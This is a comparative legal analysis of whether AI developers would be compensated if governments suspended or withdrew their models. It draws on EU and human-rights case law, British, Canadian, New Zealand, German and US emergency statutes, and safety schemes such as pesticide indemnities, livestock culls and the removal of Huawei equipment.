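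The developer's best argument is that an order against one company places the whole cost on it. Under *Mott*, the government may have to pay compensation for such a burden even when the restriction itself is justified. The government would reply that declining salmon stocks were a problem for everyone who fished, and Mr Mott hadn't created it alone, whereas a dangerous model is the developer's own product. That reply works if the model's defect is unusual, but less well if every leading model shares it and officials halt only one.

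Most of the businesses in these cases lost, so a developer would probably lose too if officials had strong evidence for halting it, heard it promptly and treated it like its competitors. It could win if officials tolerated the same flaw elsewhere or refused to listen, but *Megadat* suggests that it would probably recover far less than its own estimate of the loss.

### Halts under EU law

The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights binds EU institutions, and also national authorities when they carry out EU law, such as the EU AI Act's rules on withdrawing models. Unlike the Convention, Article 17 of the Charter expressly allows a deprivation of possessions only "subject to fair compensation being paid in good time", while the law may regulate the use of property as far as the general interest requires. A halted developer would therefore gain more under EU law than in Strasbourg if the order counted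 as a deprivation, because the Charter's text would entitle it to payment.

The closest EU precedent goes against a halted developer. In *Booker Aquaculture* (2003), Scottish authorities had ordered two fish-farming companies to destroy or slaughter stock after outbreaks of contagious fish diseases, and paid them nothing. The Court of Justice held that EU law didn't require compensation, because the measures were urgent, disease was a normal risk of fish farming, and the companies could still sell some fish that had reached market size and showed no signs of illness. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights wasn't yet binding, so the judges relied on the right to property as a general principle of EU law. A developer could argue that Article 17 of the Charter now gives owners more protection when the state destroys their property, and that deleting a model's weights is closer to destroying fish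 than suspending the model is. The government would answer that a dangerous flaw is a normal risk of building frontier models.

A developer would also struggle to get compensation from the EU for a lawful order. In *FIAMM* (2008), an Italian battery maker sought damages from the EU's institutions because it had to pay much higher American import duties after the EU's failure to comply with a World Trade Organization ruling about bananas led to them. The Court of Justice held that EU law, as it stood, had no general rule making the EU pay for losses caused by its lawful legislation. But the court added that legislation damaging property rights in a disproportionate and intolerable way may be unlawful because it provides no compensation, and the EU could then be liable. A developer might argue that *FIAMM* doesn't apply to an order against it alone, since that is an administrative decision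 rather than legislation. No EU court is known to have accepted that argument.

EU law is more helpful to a developer that holds a licence. Hungary had restricted slot machines to casinos, so amusement arcade operators lost their licences almost immediately. In *Berlington Hungary*, the European Court of Justice (2015) held that a legislature revoking such licences must offer reasonable compensation or a long enough transition for the holder to adapt. The case concerned the freedom to provide services across EU borders, which a national ban on an AI model could also restrict. A court would probably not require a transition if a model was already causing harm. But a government that imposed a precautionary ban could lose in court if it offered neither compensation nor a transition. It could avoid paying by giving developers a year's warning.

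### Investment treaties

A foreign-owned developer might also bring a claim under an investment treaty between its home country and the country that halted it, usually before private arbitrators instead of judges. In *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* (2016), the tobacco group used a treaty between Switzerland and Uruguay to claim about $22 million. Uruguay had required health warnings to cover 80% of cigarette packs and had banned the sale of more than one variant of each brand. The arbitrators rejected the claim because these were proportionate public health measures, taken in good faith and without discrimination, and they ordered the company to pay $7 million towards Uruguay's costs. A government that halted a model on good evidence would defend itself on the same grounds, while a developer singled out from its competitors could argue that the halt was discriminatory. Many developers could not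 bring such a claim. The United States has no investment treaty of this kind with Britain, France or Germany, and a company that serves European customers entirely from American data centres may have no investment in Europe to protect.

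## How have general emergency laws dealt with compensation?

A government facing a new danger may have no law written for it, so it falls back on general powers to seize property, close businesses or forbid activities. The statutes that grant these powers differ widely on compensation. Most require payment when the state takes property for its own use, but few require it when the state only orders an owner to stop an activity, which is what would happen to most halted AI developers.

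### Britain in the First World War

In May 1916, the British Army took over De Keyser's Royal Hotel in London for the headquarters staff of the Royal Flying Corps. The hotel company asked for £13,520 for the first nine months. The government replied that it owed nothing by law, but offered an ex gratia (voluntary) payment. A commission on war losses would decide how much was fair.

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled in *Attorney-General v De Keyser's Royal Hotel, Limited* (1920) that the government owed a company compensation for taking its hotel. The government had argued that it could take the hotel under the royal prerogative, the Crown's remaining power to act without Parliament. Lord Dunedin answered that the Defence Act 1842 already let the Crown take land for defence and required it to pay. Once Parliament had attached conditions to a power, the Crown could not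 avoid them by using the prerogative. Wartime legislation let ministers suspend any "restriction" on taking land, but he held that the duty to pay was not a restriction.

The difference between a right and a favour was a practical one. Lord Parmoor, another of the judges, told Parliament that the commission had refused to allow any rent for the hotel, according to Hansard's record of August 9, 1920. (Hansard is the official report of debates.)

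The commission could pay some businesses that the government had never occupied. Its terms of reference, printed in Hansard's *Defence of the Realm Losses Commission*, covered "direct and substantial loss" from interference with "property or business". But according to Hansard's report of February 27, 1917, the Chancellor, Andrew Bonar Law, said the commission could not pay for losses caused by an order "of general application". A claimant had to show "direct and particular interference" of a kind for which it could have sued a private person. When an MP asked about the drink trade, which was short of raw materials, Bonar Law replied that import controls had hurt many trades.

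The commission also rejected claims for indirect losses. In Hansard's report of November 27, 1919, an MP complained that it had refused to pay traders whom the government had ruined by commandeering the goods they depended on.

Parliament turned this practice into a legal right in the Indemnity Act 1920. The bill limited compensation to "direct" loss, and Lord Parmoor tried to delete that word. The Lord Chancellor objected that if the government requisitioned A's goods and A then broke a contract with B, the change would let B claim, and then B's customer C. The schedule to the Act also excluded compensation where the claimant's own conduct had made the government's action necessary for public security.

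The 1920 Act covered only the First World War, but it came closer to covering a halt order than any later British emergency statute. Under similar wording today, an order naming one AI developer would look like direct and particular interference with its business. The developer would still have to show that a private person would have owed it damages for doing the same thing. A ban on all large training runs would be an order of general application. A customer like Legion would be in B's position. The government's best defence would be that the developer's own dangerous model had made the order necessary.

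### The Compensation (Defence) Act 1939

Parliament passed a narrower law on September 1, 1939, the day Germany invaded Poland. The *Compensation (Defence) Act 1939* required payment when the state took possession of land, "requisitioned or acquired" other property, or carried out work on land. Requisitioning property meant taking possession of it or making the owner place it at the state's disposal.

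Owners received a reasonable rent for land, a hire charge for vehicles and a sale price for goods. The hire charges and sale prices left out any increase in value caused by the emergency. A tribunal settled disputes, and late payments earned interest of up to 5% a year.

Owners could claim nothing under the Act for an order to close. After an amendment in 1945, "work" on land included making anything there useless, so an owner could claim for any resulting fall in the land's rental value if soldiers disabled the machines in a factory, but not if an official ordered the owner to switch them off. The government also refused on principle to pay for lost profits, as a minister confirmed (Hansard, December 14, 1943). When the Board of Trade closed civilian factories from 1941 to free workers and space for the war, it left the firms that stayed open to compensate those that shut.

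The Act was generous in one respect. It defined the "exercise" of emergency powers to include their "purported exercise", so an owner could be paid even if officials had misread their powers. An American owner in the same position has to show that the taking was authorised, and the landlords in *Darby* litigated for three years to do so.

### Burmah Oil and the law that reversed it

In 1942, British commanders destroyed oil installations near Rangoon the day before the Japanese occupied the city. The facts closely resemble those of *Caltex*, in which the US Supreme Court refused to compensate oil companies for terminals destroyed in Manila. But in *Burmah Oil Company (Burma Trading) Limited v Lord Advocate* (1964), the House of Lords held by three votes to two that the Crown had to pay for property it destroyed under the royal prerogative to keep it from an enemy. The judges made an exception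 for battle damage, which included deliberate destruction in the course of fighting.

The ruling settled only a preliminary point of law, and the companies still had to prove their losses. Burmah Oil's group had claimed more than £31 million. With eight other claimants and simple interest, the total came to about £84 million.

The government responded with a bill to abolish the right, including for claims already before the courts. Niall MacDermot, a Treasury minister, argued for the government in the debate Hansard reports under *War Damage Bill* that the judges' distinction was arbitrary. A commander would owe nothing for blowing up a factory to block enemy tanks, but would owe its full value if he did so because the enemy might use it. He also thought it unfair to compensate shareholders in full when war widows lived on modest pensions. Burmah Oil had already received about £4.75 million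 after the war, which the government called help with rebuilding rather than compensation.

The retroactive effect of the *War Damage Bill* was the hardest part to defend. MacDermot argued that nobody had relied on the old law, since the company hadn't let the army destroy its plant in the hope of being paid. The government had also warned the claimants in writing that it would legislate if they won. That letter was dated June 13, 1962, almost two years before the ruling, according to a later Hansard debate on the bill.

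England's Lord Chief Justice, Lord Parker, called the bill "as blatant a piece of confiscatory legislation as it is possible to imagine", according to *Damages Bill*, a news report in the Papers Past archive. The House of Lords, sitting as a chamber of Parliament, voted to remove its retroactive effect. On May 12, 1965, according to Hansard, MacDermot asked the Commons to reject that change, and the government won.

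The *War Damage Act 1965* became law three weeks later. It provides that "No person shall be entitled at common law to receive from the Crown compensation" for lawful war damage, "whether before or after the passing of this Act".

The Act applies only to a war in which the Crown is engaged, so a developer could still cite *Burmah Oil* if the British government destroyed its weights under the prerogative in peacetime. Such cases would be rare, because ministers would almost certainly act under a statute.

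The episode matters more as a warning that Parliament can cancel a court victory. The US Congress could not abolish the right to just compensation this way, because that right comes from the Constitution. The European Convention on Human Rights now gives British claimants some protection. In *Pressos Compania Naviera v. Belgium* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights found that Belgium had violated the Convention by retroactively cancelling shipowners' claims over accidents they blamed on negligent harbour and river pilots. A British court could declare a new version of the 1965 Act incompatible with the Convention, but could not strike it down.

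MacDermot's point about reliance is also weaker against an AI developer than it was against Burmah Oil, because a developer's decision to spend billions rests partly on its understanding of what the law allows. The government could still answer that few investors fund a model because they expect compensation if it proves dangerous.

### The Civil Contingencies Act 2004

Britain's current general emergency law, the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*, leaves decisions about compensation to ministers. They can make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. Damage to human welfare includes disruption of communications, energy, money supplies or health services, so a major AI-driven cyberattack could qualify. The emergency must have happened, be happening or be about to happen, and the new rules must be needed urgently.

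Section 22 of the UK's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 allows emergency regulations to provide for "the requisition or confiscation of property (with or without compensation)", and for the destruction of property on the same terms. It also allows ministers to prohibit "other specified activities", without mentioning compensation. Ministers could therefore requisition a developer's chips, delete its weights or forbid it to run a model. They would decide whether to pay, how much, and whether a tribunal should hear disputes.

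The Human Rights Act 1998, which lets people enforce the Convention in British courts, limits that freedom. A minister must declare that the regulations are compatible with Convention rights, and they can't amend the Human Rights Act. The 2004 Act also treats the regulations as subordinate legislation, so a court can quash them, which it can't do to an Act of Parliament.

The Convention normally requires payment when a state takes property, but often not when it only restricts how property is used. Choosing "without compensation" is therefore much riskier for a minister who seizes property than for one who closes a business.

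Emergency regulations also lapse after 30 days, or seven days after ministers lay them before Parliament if either House hasn't approved them by then. Order A, the 90-day suspension, would need three sets of regulations, and each would give Parliament a chance to demand compensation. Order B, the permanent withdrawal, would need a different law.

Ministers have never used the emergency powers in the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026) explains that governments usually prefer laws written for particular sectors. In 2020, for example, ministers closed businesses under public health law, which came with grants and wage support but no right to compensation.

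The review invited comments between July 14 and October 4, 2026. It asked whether the conditions for making emergency regulations were still appropriate, partly because the public inquiry into COVID-19 had suggested that the powers might serve as a stopgap early in a serious emergency. None of its questions on these powers concerned compensation, so anyone who wanted to raise it had to use a general comment box limited to 250 words. The phrase "with or without compensation" will matter much more than it has so far if governments start using the Act as a stopgap.

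### Canada and New Zealand

Canada's *Emergencies Act* has the broadest compensation provision of any statute discussed here. Under section 48, a minister must award "reasonable compensation to any person who suffers loss, injury or damage" because of anything "done, or purported to be done" under the Act's emergency powers. This wording covers businesses that officials closed as well as those whose property they took, even if the orders were unlawful. A dissatisfied claimant can appeal to an assessor, who is a Federal Court judge.

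The Act also lets ministers requisition property in some emergencies and direct people to provide essential services for reasonable compensation. In an international emergency they can control a specified industry, and this power would be the most likely basis for halting an AI developer. The developer would then have a good argument that section 48 covers its losses. It might not recover all of them, because "reasonable" compensation can be less than market value and the cabinet can make rules on how to assess claims.

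The government first used the Act in February 2022, to end protests by truck drivers and others against pandemic rules. The emergency lasted nine days, and banks froze about 280 accounts. The regulations entitled people to market prices if officials directed them to provide services such as towing, and stated that anyone who suffered a loss could apply for compensation under the Act.

A federal judge ruled in 2024 that declaring the emergency had been unreasonable, and an appeal court agreed in January 2026. The words "purported to be done" should still allow claimants to be compensated despite these rulings. But no award under section 48 is publicly known, so its scope remains untested. The government offered Ottawa businesses up to C$20 million in ex gratia payments, but these were for losses caused by the protests rather than by its own orders.

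New Zealand's Civil Defence Emergency Management Act, as passed in 2002, distinguishes more clearly between taking property and stopping an activity. Officials can requisition vehicles, equipment and other property in an emergency, and the owner is entitled to reasonable compensation for its use and for any loss or damage while officials control it. Officials can also tell anyone to "stop any activity that may cause or substantially contribute to an emergency", which could include running a dangerous AI model. The right to compensation for requisition does not extend to that power. A developer would therefore be compensated if officials requisitioned its servers for the emergency response, but probably not if they ordered it to switch the servers off.

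### Germany's closed businesses

Section 56 of Germany's Infection Protection Act compensates people whom the authorities bar from their jobs because they carry, or may carry, an infectious disease. Self-employed people whose business stops as a result can also ask for a reasonable share of their running costs. Section 65 covers property damage and other substantial financial losses caused by measures to prevent a disease from appearing, but it excludes owners whose property is contaminated or suspected of being contaminated.

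In March 2020, the state of Brandenburg closed restaurants and banned hotels from taking tourists. The owner of a hotel and restaurant with no infections on the premises received €60,000 in emergency aid and sued for about €27,000 more. The Federal Court of Justice rejected his claim in March 2022.

The court held that section 56 applies to people whom officials restrict individually as possible sources of infection, but the owner had lost income under a general closure. Section 65 didn't help him either, because the disease was already spreading and the closure was meant to fight it. The judges refused his request to extend the two sections by analogy, because the legislature had deliberately kept compensation narrow. They also declined to use judge-made rules on compensation for special sacrifices, reasoning that only the legislature could decide how society should share the cost of a pandemic.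 In 2023 the court rejected a similar claim by a hairdresser who had closed for six weeks.

Under section 56, a person who might be infectious can receive more compensation than a healthy business. The payment works as income support, which encourages people to obey quarantine orders instead of hiding an infection. A law that paid developers for reporting dangerous models might similarly discourage them from hiding the danger.

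Section 65 would be the more natural model for an AI statute, and its exclusion would probably decide most cases. Developers would have a claim after a precautionary ban on training, because the ban would resemble a measure to prevent disease. The exclusion would apply to a developer halted because of a flaw in its own model, as it does to the owner of contaminated goods.

### Emergency statutes in the United States

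Under section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, a President who has proclaimed a war, a threat of war or another national emergency may close radio stations, remove their equipment, or let a government department use or control them "upon just compensation to the owners". A similar power over wire communications requires war or a threat of war.

It isn't clear that an owner is entitled to payment for closure alone. The phrase about just compensation comes at the end of a long sentence and may apply only to its last part, about use and control. The next part of section 706, which explains how to calculate the payment, supports that reading because it refers only to "such use or control". An owner could reply that Congress put all these powers in one sentence, so the promise of compensation applies to all of them.

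The payment procedure is unusually helpful to owners. The President determines the amount and certifies it to Congress. An owner who thinks it too low receives 75% and may sue for more. If the government took over the hypothetical model for 90 days and certified $400 million, the developer could collect $300 million and would not have to rely only on its own funds during the lawsuit. It would first have to show that section 706 applied to its servers. Congress wrote the section for telephone lines and radio masts, and lawyers have long disagreed about how much of the internet it covers.

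The Defense Production Act of 1950 originally allowed the President to requisition goods for just compensation, but Congress let that power expire in 1953. The government has since relied on its powers to put its own orders ahead of other customers' and to control the distribution of scarce materials and services. A company that fills a government order is paid for the goods. Under the regulations, officials can also direct a company to stop or reduce production, much like the wartime order that closed the gold mines in *Central Eureka*. The Act provides no compensation for complying with such a directive, but it does protect companies from being sued for breaking other contracts in order to comply, which would spare a halted developer some of its customers' claims.

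The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the President block transactions and freeze property in response to an unusual foreign threat. It similarly protects companies that comply in good faith but has no provision for compensating them.

That silence does not rule out a constitutional claim. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld the President's suspension of American companies' claims against Iran as part of the deal that freed the embassy hostages. It left open whether the suspension was a taking and said Dames & Moore could seek compensation in the Court of Claims. But owners in sanctions cases have usually failed to prove a taking, which they would not have to do if a statute provided for payment.

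### Requisition and closure compared

| Statute | Trigger | What the state must pay for | Who decides | Does it cover a pure order to stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Indemnity Act 1920 | First World War | Direct loss from interference with property or business | War Compensation Court or another tribunal | Possibly, if aimed at one business |
| UK Compensation (Defence) Act 1939 | Second World War | Land, goods and vehicles taken, and work on land | Tribunal | No |
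| UK War Damage Act 1965 | War involving the Crown | Nothing at common law for lawful damage | Parliament, if it creates a scheme | No |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | Serious emergency and urgent need | Whatever the regulations provide | Ministers, subject to Parliament and the courts | Only if ministers choose |
| Canada's Emergencies Act | Declared national emergency | Any loss from use of the emergency powers | Minister, then an assessor | Yes, on its wording |
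| New Zealand's Civil Defence Emergency Management Act 2002 | State of emergency | Use of requisitioned property, and loss or damage to it | The authority that pays, then the courts | Probably not |
| Germany's Infection Protection Act | Infectious disease | Earnings of possible carriers, and losses from preventive measures | State authorities, then the courts | For those groups, but not general closures |
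| US Communications Act, section 706 | Proclaimed war or emergency | Use or control of stations | President, then the courts | Unclear |
| US Defense Production Act | National defence needs | Goods and services the government orders | Contract terms | No |
| US International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Unusual foreign threat | Nothing specified | Courts, under the Constitution | No |

Governments have good reasons to compensate owners more readily for requisition than for closure. A government that requisitions a hotel gets something it would otherwise have had to rent, and if it could take hotels for nothing it would take too many. Rents and sale prices are also easier to establish than the profits a closed business might have made. A general closure can affect so many people that full compensation would be unaffordable, as the Lord Chancellor in 1920 and the German court in 2022 recognised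 in different ways. Officials also often close a business because it is dangerous, while the owner of a requisitioned hotel has usually done nothing wrong.

These reasons do not all apply equally to an order against one AI developer. Its lost profits would be hard to measure, and its model might well be dangerous. But paying one company would not bankrupt the state, and if the model later proved safe, the developer would be in much the same moral position as the hotel owner. The 1920 Act accounted for such cases by distinguishing general orders from particular interference, but the 1939 Act dropped this distinction.

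Paying only for requisition can also tempt officials to choose a cheaper order. Suppose a government wanted a developer's chips for its own research. It would owe a fair hire charge if it requisitioned them, but under most of these statutes it would owe nothing if it suspended the developer's model on safety grounds. It could then offer to rent the idle chips from an owner that badly needed the money.

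## Which safety laws have paid firms for banned or withdrawn products?

General emergency laws seldom pay owners who were only ordered to stop operating. Some narrower safety laws do pay, usually because legislators had particular owners in mind, such as farmers with infected cattle or dealers whose stock was suddenly banned. Most pay for goods but not for lost business. One American scheme also paid the manufacturers of banned pesticides, but Congress cut it back after 16 years.

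### Banned pesticides

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can take a pesticide off the market by cancelling its registration if it proves too dangerous. If the danger is imminent, the EPA can suspend the registration in the meantime. From 1972, the EPA had to pay an indemnity to anyone holding a pesticide that it had both suspended and cancelled. Manufacturers, dealers and farmers could all recover their losses up to the cost of the product, according to EPA's *FIFRA Amendments of 1988* (1988). Ferguson and Gray (1989), in *1988 FIFRA Amendments*, explain that stocks of farm chemicals are very large just before a growing season, so a sudden ban could cause their holders heavy losses.

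The EPA's pesticide compensation scheme became expensive in the 1980s. Claims over two banned products, the herbicide 2,4,5-T/silvex and the fumigant ethylene dibromide, came to more than $30 million, when the agency's whole pesticide programme had a budget of about $60 million a year. In October 1986 the EPA suspended dinoseb, a weedkiller linked to birth defects, and expected about $40 million more in claims. It also had to dispose of banned stocks on request, at an estimated cost of over $195 million for the three products.

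Critics argued that these costs discouraged the EPA from banning anything else. A House committee made this argument in a 1987 report, *Soaring Subsidies for Banned Pesticides Stymie Safety Reviews*. Representative Mike Synar said that spending on disposing of ethylene dibromide was already "irrevocably compromising" the agency's efforts to suspend other unsafe pesticides. This is evidence that the spending used up money meant for safety reviews, not that officials avoided bans because they feared the cost.

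The best-known case in which a regulator may have held back from a ban to avoid paying for it is chlordane, a termite killer. In 1987 EPA staff had drafted a notice to cancel it, but the agency instead settled with the manufacturer, Velsicol. Velsicol stopped making and selling chlordane, and exterminators could use up their existing stocks. According to RACHEL's Hazardous Waste News, an advocacy newsletter, the settlement spared the agency from having to buy and destroy those stocks. The newsletter also reports that the responsible EPA official, John Moore, denied that money played any part. Moore argued that Velsicol could have made and sold far more chlordane during a long legal fight. The D.C. Circuit accepted that reasoning in *National Coalition Against the Misuse of Pesticides v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1989).

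The EPA told the same court that it had used its emergency suspension power only three times before. This could reflect reluctance, or the fact that an emergency suspension required much stronger evidence than an ordinary cancellation. The agency suspended dinoseb despite the size of the likely claims, which counts against the theory that indemnities prevented bans. The theory is still plausible, but it rests on testimony and a few disputed episodes, and nobody seems to have measured the effect.

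Indemnities could also affect manufacturers' behaviour. The D.C. Circuit remarked in a footnote that a manufacturer facing cancellation had "every incentive to persist in his production effort", because the government would usually have to cover the cost of unsold stock. The exception was a manufacturer that hid what it knew about the danger. The footnote was a judge's reasoning, not a finding about any company's behaviour, and it left out the rule that the EPA had to suspend a product as well as cancel it before anyone could claim. A useful side effect of the scheme was that holders who wanted money told the agency where their stocks were.

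Even a manufacturer with a clear right to payment could wait years for it. Cedar Chemical, one of dinoseb's makers, at first contested the ban. Its lawyer later said it gave up because the product had been off the market for a year and a hearing would take at least two more. In December 1987 Cedar accepted cancellation, and the EPA agreed to process its claim quickly. But growers and food processors who wanted to keep using dinoseb sued, and the Attorney General refused to release the money until their case was over. In *Cedar Chemical Corp. v. United States* (1989), almost three years after the suspension, the U.S. Claims Court held that Cedar had to wait and, unlike an owner who proves a taking, was owed no interest.

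### What Congress changed in 1988

Congress first took the cost of indemnities out of the EPA's budget. From December 1987, the money came from the permanent fund that pays court judgments against the government. This addressed the complaint that the cost discouraged regulators from banning products, but many in Congress also objected to paying manufacturers at all. *Frightening Tale of Dinoseb Is Rule, Not Exception* (1988), an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, called the scheme a "government insurance policy for marketing defective products".

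The amendments of October 1988 kept an automatic right to payment for end users, such as farmers. Dealers must seek a refund from whoever sold them the product, unless the seller warned them in writing that it wouldn't give one. The government pays dealers only if the seller is insolvent and can't. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 136m. Indemnities*, a manufacturer can be paid only if Congress votes the money specifically for that purpose. It gets nothing if it knew its product was unfit for registration and kept producing it without telling the EPA. No payment can exceed either the cost of the product or its market value just before the suspension.

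EPA applied these rules after its 2024 ban on DCPA, a weedkiller that could harm unborn babies. The manufacturer, AMVAC, took back unopened stock and refunded its customers. Farmers with a remaining loss could claim the cost of the product from the government, but EPA told them it wouldn't pay for transport or for crops they lost without the weedkiller.

Ferguson and Gray predicted that buyers would insist on a promise of reimbursement, which would favour financially strong manufacturers. AI customers might similarly ask for a refund clause covering halt orders, which a start-up could offer less credibly than Google could.

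A halted AI developer is much like a pesticide manufacturer. Each creates the product, bears much of the loss, and may learn of a flaw only after officials have approved a release. Under current pesticide rules, the developer would receive nothing without a special vote of Congress. Even the pre-1988 rules would have paid much less than its full loss. For Order B, the permanent withdrawal, a cap at cost would limit the claim to the $2 billion that the hypothetical developer spent on its model. If the government then deducted the $3 billion of technology the developer could reuse, it would owe nothing.

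### Paying for a competitor's data

Pesticide law also requires companies to pay for using each other's safety data. Safety tests are expensive, so a second company that wants to sell a similar product would rather rely on the first company's results. Under amendments passed in 1978, the first company has exclusive use of its data on a new active ingredient for ten years. For 15 years after a company submits data, the EPA can use the data to assess a competitor's product only if the competitor offers to pay. If the two can't agree on a price, an arbitrator sets it, and a court can overturn the award only for fraud, misrepresentation or other misconduct.

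*Monsanto*, which established that trade secrets can be property, also dealt with this system. The Supreme Court held that a data owner had to seek compensation for the EPA's use of its data through arbitration first, and could then sue under the Tucker Act for any shortfall. In *Thomas v. Union Carbide* (1985), the Court rejected the argument that only a judge could decide such disputes. The statute doesn't tell arbitrators how to calculate a fair price, so companies have argued about whether the price should reflect the cost of the tests or the value of getting to market sooner.

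This would be a sensible model for a law that made one AI developer share its safety research, or even its weights, with others. The companies that benefited would pay, and the taxpayer would cover only losses that arbitration left uncompensated. It fits a halt order less well, because although competitors gain when a rival's model goes off sale, no single competitor receives anything an arbitrator could price.

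### Slaughtered livestock

Governments compensate farmers more reliably than almost any other property owners. Under the US Animal Health Protection Act, the Agriculture Department must pay the fair market value of animals it orders destroyed to control a disease, minus any compensation the owner gets from other sources. It pays nothing for animals that caught the disease because their owner broke the rules.

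In Britain, compensation for diseased livestock depends on the disease. The Animal Health Act 1981 requires the government to pay what cattle and sheep with foot-and-mouth disease were worth before they became infected. For poultry with avian influenza, the government pays only for birds that are still healthy when it culls them, so a farmer who reports an outbreak quickly is paid for more birds.

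The foot-and-mouth outbreak of 2001 shows how expensive compensation can become. The authorities slaughtered more than six million animals. The National Audit Office, which examines British government spending, put the cost to the public sector at over £3 billion, including about £1.1 billion in compensation for slaughtered animals and destroyed property. To speed up the slaughter, ministers offered standard rates so that farmers wouldn't have to wait for a valuation. The rates were generous, and valuers came to treat them as a minimum. Hotels and tourist attractions that lost visitors when the countryside closed had no right to compensation. Neither did farmers who couldn't move healthy animals to market, though some could sell them to the government under a voluntary scheme.

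Full compensation did not guarantee prompt reporting. Investigators traced the outbreak to a pig farm in Northumberland, where the disease had probably been present for weeks before anyone reported it. A court later convicted the farmer of failing to report the disease and of feeding his pigs untreated waste. Reporting the disease would have exposed the illegal feeding, so the prospect of payment gave him little reason to come forward. An AI developer that had skipped its own safety tests might also have little reason to report a problem.

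Economists have found some evidence that farmers respond to payment. Fred Kuchler and Shannon Hamm (2000) studied four decades of the American campaign against scrapie, a fatal brain disease of sheep, and found that farmers presented more infected sheep when the indemnity was high compared with the market price. It is hard to tell from the study whether farmers were reporting disease they would otherwise have hidden or had become less careful to avoid it. A theoretical paper by Benjamin Gramig, Richard Horan and Christopher Wolf (2009) treats prevention and reporting as separate problems, because a farmer first decides how much to spend on prevention and later whether to report. A single payment is poorly suited to encouraging both.

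Avian influenza in the United States gives more reason to worry that farms expecting compensation will take too few precautions. After the outbreak of 2014 and 2015, the Agriculture Department required larger poultry farms to adopt biosecurity plans before they could receive compensation. It has paid farmers more than $1 billion since the virus returned in 2022, and some large farms have been infected several times. At the end of 2024, the department began requiring previously infected farms to pass an inspection before they could claim for another outbreak. Officials evidently concluded that a written plan wasn't enough, though repeated infections don't prove that farmers were careless, since wild birds carry the virus.

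The comparison with AI depends on why officials halt a model. Farmers rarely create the disease that infects their animals, though they know the risk and can reduce it. A developer whose own safeguards fail is more to blame. But if the government halted every model with a certain design and some turned out to be safe, their developers would be much more like the farmers whose healthy herds the authorities culled in 2001.

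### Secret inventions

The US Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers something closer to a halt order. The government can order a patent applicant to keep an invention secret if it thinks publication would harm national security. The patent office then withholds the patent, and the inventor can't publish the invention or sell it to most customers. Orders last a year, but the government can renew them indefinitely. About 6,000 are in force.

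The Act lets an inventor claim compensation both for the government's use of the invention and for "damage caused by the order of secrecy". The second ground matters most for AI because it covers owners whose work the government has halted but not used. Once the patent office finds that it would otherwise grant the patent, the inventor can apply to the agency that asked for secrecy, which can settle the claim. If the two sides can't agree, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest.

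Few inventors are known to have received much, mainly because it is hard to prove what they would have earned from a product that nobody was allowed to see. In *Constant v. United States* (1982), the Claims Court awarded an inventor nothing because he couldn't show that the secrecy order had caused him any actual loss. A developer ordered to stop training would have the same problem, but one with a model already on sale could use its accounts as evidence of lost earnings.

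An inventor placed under a secrecy order has usually done nothing wrong, often can't predict the order, and bears the loss alone. A developer halted because foreign governments might misuse its model could make the same points. But inventions under these orders are often dangerous only if other people learn how they work, whereas a model on sale can do harm even while its weights remain secret.

### Huawei and ZTE equipment

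In 2020 the United States and Britain decided to remove Chinese telecommunications equipment from their networks for security reasons. The American government offered to pay, while the British government gave operators more time.

The US programme, which grew out of the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of March 2020, reimburses smaller carriers for the reasonable cost of removing, destroying and replacing equipment made by Huawei and ZTE. Many of these carriers serve rural areas and bought the equipment because it was cheap. Congress provided $1.9 billion, but the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved costs of about $5 billion, so it could promise most carriers only about 40% of their approved costs.

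The shortfall lasted for more than two years. Carriers told the FCC that they couldn't finish the work, and some warned that they might have to close parts of their networks. Because the money was short, the FCC repeatedly extended their deadlines, and equipment that Congress considered a security threat stayed in use. In December 2024 Congress let the FCC borrow another $3.08 billion from the Treasury, which it would repay by auctioning radio spectrum.

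In July 2020, Britain told its operators to stop buying new Huawei equipment for 5G networks by the end of that year and to remove existing equipment by the end of 2027. Ministers expected the policy to cost the industry up to £2 billion, and they offered no compensation. BT estimated its own cost at about £500 million. Seven years is long enough for an operator to replace much of its equipment when it would have needed upgrading anyway. The government later extended an earlier deadline for removing Huawei from the most sensitive parts of the networks.

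The carriers hadn't created the danger, but they had some warning, because in 2012 the House intelligence committee urged American companies to buy from suppliers other than Huawei and ZTE. The cost was most serious for small rural carriers, which had few customers to share it. The carriers are comparable to companies that have built a halted AI model into their products and have to replace it. Huawei and ZTE, which are closer to the position of an AI developer, received nothing from the programme.

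### Children's sleepwear and handguns

In the early 1970s, US safety rules required children's sleepwear to resist fire, and many manufacturers complied by treating the fabric with a chemical called Tris. Tests then suggested that Tris could cause cancer, and in April 1977 the Consumer Product Safety Commission banned the garments. Congress passed a bill in 1978 to let the companies recover their losses, but President Carter vetoed it because he objected to making taxpayers cover the cost of a hazardous product. A law passed at the end of 1982 let the companies bring their claims in the Claims Court.

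The manufacturers' best argument was that they had used Tris to meet government rules. The rules hadn't required Tris, but they had created the demand for it, and few clothing companies could have known of the cancer risk before the tests. An AI developer could make a similar argument if regulators had required a safeguard that later turned out to cause the flaw. The argument would be less convincing if officials had only tested and approved the developer's model.

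Britain's Firearms (Amendment) Act 1997 compensated owners who surrendered handguns that had become illegal. They could take a flat £150 for each gun, accept a listed price or ask for an individual valuation. Owners handed in about 162,000 handguns, and the scheme cost roughly £90 million. Gun dealers and shooting clubs received nothing for lost business. A wholesaler challenged this under the European Convention on Human Rights and lost.

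The owners of legal handguns hadn't committed the crime that led to the ban, though gun laws had been tightening for decades. Most owners lost little and specialist dealers lost heavily, whereas an order against one AI model puts most of the loss on a single company.

### Makers and buyers

| Owner | Who created the danger? | Could the owner have known? | Who bore the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pesticide manufacturer | The manufacturer | Often only after newer tests | A few companies, plus dealers and farmers |
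| Livestock farmer | Usually a disease from elsewhere | The risk, but not the timing | Farms in the affected area |
| Inventor under a secrecy order | People who might misuse the invention | Sometimes | One inventor or company |
| Telecommunications carrier | The equipment's supplier | Yes, at least from 2012 | Mainly small rural carriers in the US |
| Sleepwear manufacturer | The chemical, used to meet a safety rule | Probably not before the tests | One small industry |
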